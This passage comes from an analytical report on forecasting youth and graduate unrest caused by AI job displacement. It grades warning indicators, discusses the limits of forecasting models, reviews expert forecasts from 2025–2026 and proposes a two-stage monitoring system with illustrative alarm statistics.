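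Many people recommend trust in government as an early-warning indicator. Outlook Business' *AI, Gig Work, Rising Income Inequality Are Reshaping Youth Futures* describes a World Economic Forum report, *Youth Pulse 2026*, which warns that declining trust in institutions can raise the risk of instability and gives Nepal as an example. But researchers chose that example after an uprising, so it cannot show how often trust falls without one. Unrest may also cause trust to fall, since people who have watched police shoot demonstrators tend to think less of the government. Surveys of trust are fairly reliable in democracies, but Kuran's theory implies that in dictatorships they are least reliable when forecasters most need them.

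Regime type helps identify which countries are at risk, at least for severe instability, since it was by far the strongest predictor in Goldstone and colleagues' model. It is nearly useless for predicting when instability will start, because most countries keep the same type of regime for decades. In rich democracies, the related indicator to watch is factionalism, or winner-take-all politics. According to GlobalCapital, anger in richer Western states shows mainly in the rise of far-right and sometimes far-left parties, and in the resulting gridlock in France. The growth of these parties does not make a country factional in the model's sense, but it is a reason to watch how losing parties respond to election results.

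Divisions in the security forces matter most to whether a government falls, and they are the hardest to see. In Madagascar, an elite military unit ousted President Andry Rajoelina in 2025 after weeks of protest. The same unit's mutiny had helped bring him to power in 2009, so a past mutiny may be a better guide than officers' public statements. Unpaid wages, sudden dismissals of commanders and refusals to carry out orders are also signs of division, but governments try hard to hide them.

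The table grades each indicator as a warning of unrest. The grades are judgements, and the table marks any indicator that nobody has tested.

| Indicator | Moves early | Separates unrest from calm | Quick | Comparable | Hard to alter | Grade and main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate unemployment relative to all workers | Sometimes, by years | Weakly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Fair: locates pressure, but can stay high for years without unrest |
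| Graduate underemployment | Untested | Untested | Partly | Poorly | Mostly | Poor: hardly changes, and is high in subjects that AI has not affected |
| Entry-level vacancies in AI-exposed occupations | Earliest sign in the job market | Untested | Yes | Partly | Yes | Promising: best view of AI's effect, with no record before uprisings |
| Graduate pay against expectation | Probably late | Somewhat | No | Partly | Mostly | Fair for research, poor for warning: surveys are too rare |
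| Applicants per public-sector post | Untested | No | Yes | Poorly | No | Poor alone: shows which unfair rule would anger people |
| Past unrest | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Partly | Good: among the strongest predictors, but misses first outbreaks |
| Neighbours' unrest | By weeks | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Mostly | Good: helps with timing, though protests may not spread |
| Food prices | By months | Yes | Yes | Yes | World prices only | Good in poorer countries, weak in rich ones |
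| Trust in government | Unclear | Untested | Partly | Partly | Partly | Fair in democracies, poor where people fear to answer honestly |
| Regime type | Rarely changes | Strongly, for severe instability | Partly | Yes | Mostly | Good for identifying countries at risk, poor for timing |
| Divisions in the security forces | Often by days | For the fall of governments | No | Poorly | No | Poor as a warning: decisive, but hidden until late |

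None of the labour indicators is graded good, partly because few researchers have tested them. The political and price indicators have better records, but those records cover all kinds of unrest, most of it unrelated to graduates.

### Why old models may misjudge AI displacement

The data used to build models of unrest come mostly from countries that were poorer, younger and less democratic than the United States or western Europe, and from decades when graduates' prospects usually changed slowly. If AI displaced graduates quickly in a rich democracy, forecasters would be applying those models to conditions the data do not cover.

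The rise in graduate unemployment could also be larger than any in the data, which is a technical problem for forecasting models. Tunisia's rate took four years to rise by about eight percentage points. If AI raised a country's rate from 5% to 35% in two years, a random forest, the type of model the IMF used, could not extrapolate to the new level. If none of its trees split countries at a rate above 20%, it would give the same estimate for 21% and 35%. A logistic regression assumes a constant effect on the odds, so its estimate would keep rising. If the risk of unrest started at 5% and each extra point of unemployment raised the odds by 3%, the regression would put the final risk at about 11%. A forest fitted to the same relationship up to 20% would stop at about 8%. Both models would give the same estimates for every past case, so past data could not show which was right about the new case.

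AI could also produce combinations of conditions that used to be rare, such as strong economic growth with high graduate unemployment. A model fitted to few such cases could not reliably estimate which of the two matters more for instability.

The speed of the decline might also change how people react. If demand for a subject falls over twenty years, later students can choose something else, but a collapse within three years leaves several cohorts with the wrong degree. Models fitted on slow changes would probably underestimate their anger. But the models could instead overestimate it, because a sudden shock is hard for politicians to ignore and can bring help that a gradual decline seldom does. When American unemployment jumped to almost 15% in April 2020, Congress paid large supplements to people who had lost their jobs.

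The relationships between indicators and instability change over time even without AI. Bowlsby and colleagues found that Goldstone's model became less accurate after 2004. Forecasters can refit their models every year and give recent years more weight, but this helps them predict AI-driven unrest only after some has happened.

Anger about AI may also take forms that the models do not count. Cameron reports that in November 2026 American voters opposed data centre development in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, and that fear for jobs was part of the wider opposition to AI. Electricity bills and water use were more immediate reasons for those votes. A model trained on riots and demonstrations would not capture the votes, although they are the clearest political reaction to AI so far.

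### Proposals and expert forecasts from 2025 and 2026

Experts disagree about how fast AI will displace workers, and so about how badly the old models might fail. In July 2026, Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, did not see a "significant impact of AI on the U.S. labor market" (Lichtenberg 2026, *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*). That same month, economists and tech leaders jointly warned that governments and companies need to prepare (Bramwell 2026, *Economists, Tech Leaders Warn AI Could Bring 'Large-Scale Job Displacement'*). Goldman Sachs expects displacement to have a larger effect after 2027. Frazier and Turan (2026), on the podcast *Scaling Laws*, discuss forecasts from Metaculus, the prediction platform Turan runs. The forecasts include a possible fall in total American employment by 2035 and diverge sharply from official projections.

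Forecasts about political consequences are vaguer than these job forecasts or concern something else. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys panels of experts and skilled amateur forecasters, asked how likely it is that one of the ten largest economies will slide into authoritarianism, and tied many of its questions to scenarios for AI progress. The scenarios are useful because they separate disagreement about AI from disagreement about politics. But rulers can dismantle a democracy without street protests, so the answers would be of little help in predicting protest by graduates.

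In *The overlooked global risk of the AI precariat* (2025), political scientist Maha Hosain Aziz predicts that people whose professions become obsolete may turn repeatedly on their governments. Aziz suggests an "AI Anxiety Index" to track how losing an occupation affects mental health. *The First-Rung Problem* (2026) develops an index of the same name as an early-warning tool for comparing countries, with a ten-country pilot in 2025, and discusses the risks to governments' legitimacy.

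An independent survey of anxiety that used the same questions everywhere would produce comparable data that governments would find hard to alter. However, there would be no data from earlier years, and a pilot in ten countries would cover few uprisings, if any, to learn from. Anxiety may also not predict protest, because people who are worried about their careers may work longer hours, retrain or withdraw from politics, as many disappointed graduates have done.

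Surveys of experts produce less precise warning signs. GRC Report's *Global Risks Report 2026 Warns of a More Uncertain, Competitive, & Fragmented World* says that respondents to the World Economic Forum's annual risk survey pointed to the rise of "streets versus elites" narratives. Forecasters can't test the accuracy of that warning without a way to count such narratives and a threshold for concern.

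A forecast of AI-related unrest would be easy to score if it specified an outcome, a place and a deadline. For example, forecasters could estimate the chance that at least 100,000 people will demonstrate on one day in a G7 country before the end of 2028, with graduate jobs or AI as the organisers' main demand. A panel could give new estimates every six months, and its members' accuracy could be compared once the outcome was known.

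### A two-stage watch

A warning system could start with labour data to identify where pressure is building, then use political data to judge when unrest may break out, since each is better suited to that task.

Every quarter, analysts would compare each country's junior vacancies in exposed occupations, graduate unemployment by subject and applicants per public post with its own past figures. This avoids much of the trouble with differing definitions, as long as the government has not changed its method. Where these figures had worsened, analysts would then check protests (especially on campuses), nearby unrest and food prices every week. They would also keep a calendar of court rulings, examinations and other decisions about who gets public jobs or university places, because several recent movements began with such decisions.

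This system would have worked quite well in Bangladesh, where graduate unemployment had been high for years and Sheikh Hasina fled two months after the quota ruling. Nepal would have been much harder. Youth unemployment was also high there, but the prime minister resigned only days after the ban on social media. The United States would have been on the watch list since 2021, and most protests found in the weekly checks would have been about other subjects.

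The order of the stages has a drawback. Continuing the illustrative example, suppose a political signal appears in 70% of unrest years and 20% of calm ones, and is independent of the labour signal within each group. The table shows the results for 1,000 country-years if analysts use each signal alone, or raise an alarm only when both are present.

| Rule for raising an alarm | Unrest years caught (of 160) | False alarms | Precision | Recall |
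|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour signal only | 80 | 294 | 21% | 50% |
| Political signal only | 112 | 168 | 40% | 70% |
| Both signals | 56 | 59 | 49% | 35% |

Requiring both the labour and political signals makes alarms more reliable, but it catches only half as many unrest years as the political signal alone. Most of the missed events would be protests about food, corruption or police violence in countries where graduates were doing reasonably well. Labour data should therefore decide which countries get closer attention, but it should not prevent an alarm when the political signs are strong.

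That calculation covers unrest of every kind. For predicting only movements in which graduates play a large part, the labour signal should separate unrest from calm better than the illustrative 50% against 35%, but nobody has measured how much better. Dahlum's data on who took part in campaigns would be a starting point, but they end in 2006 and include only campaigns for regime change. Researchers would have to extend them to ordinary protests and to the years since ChatGPT's release before they could replace the illustrative percentages with measured ones.
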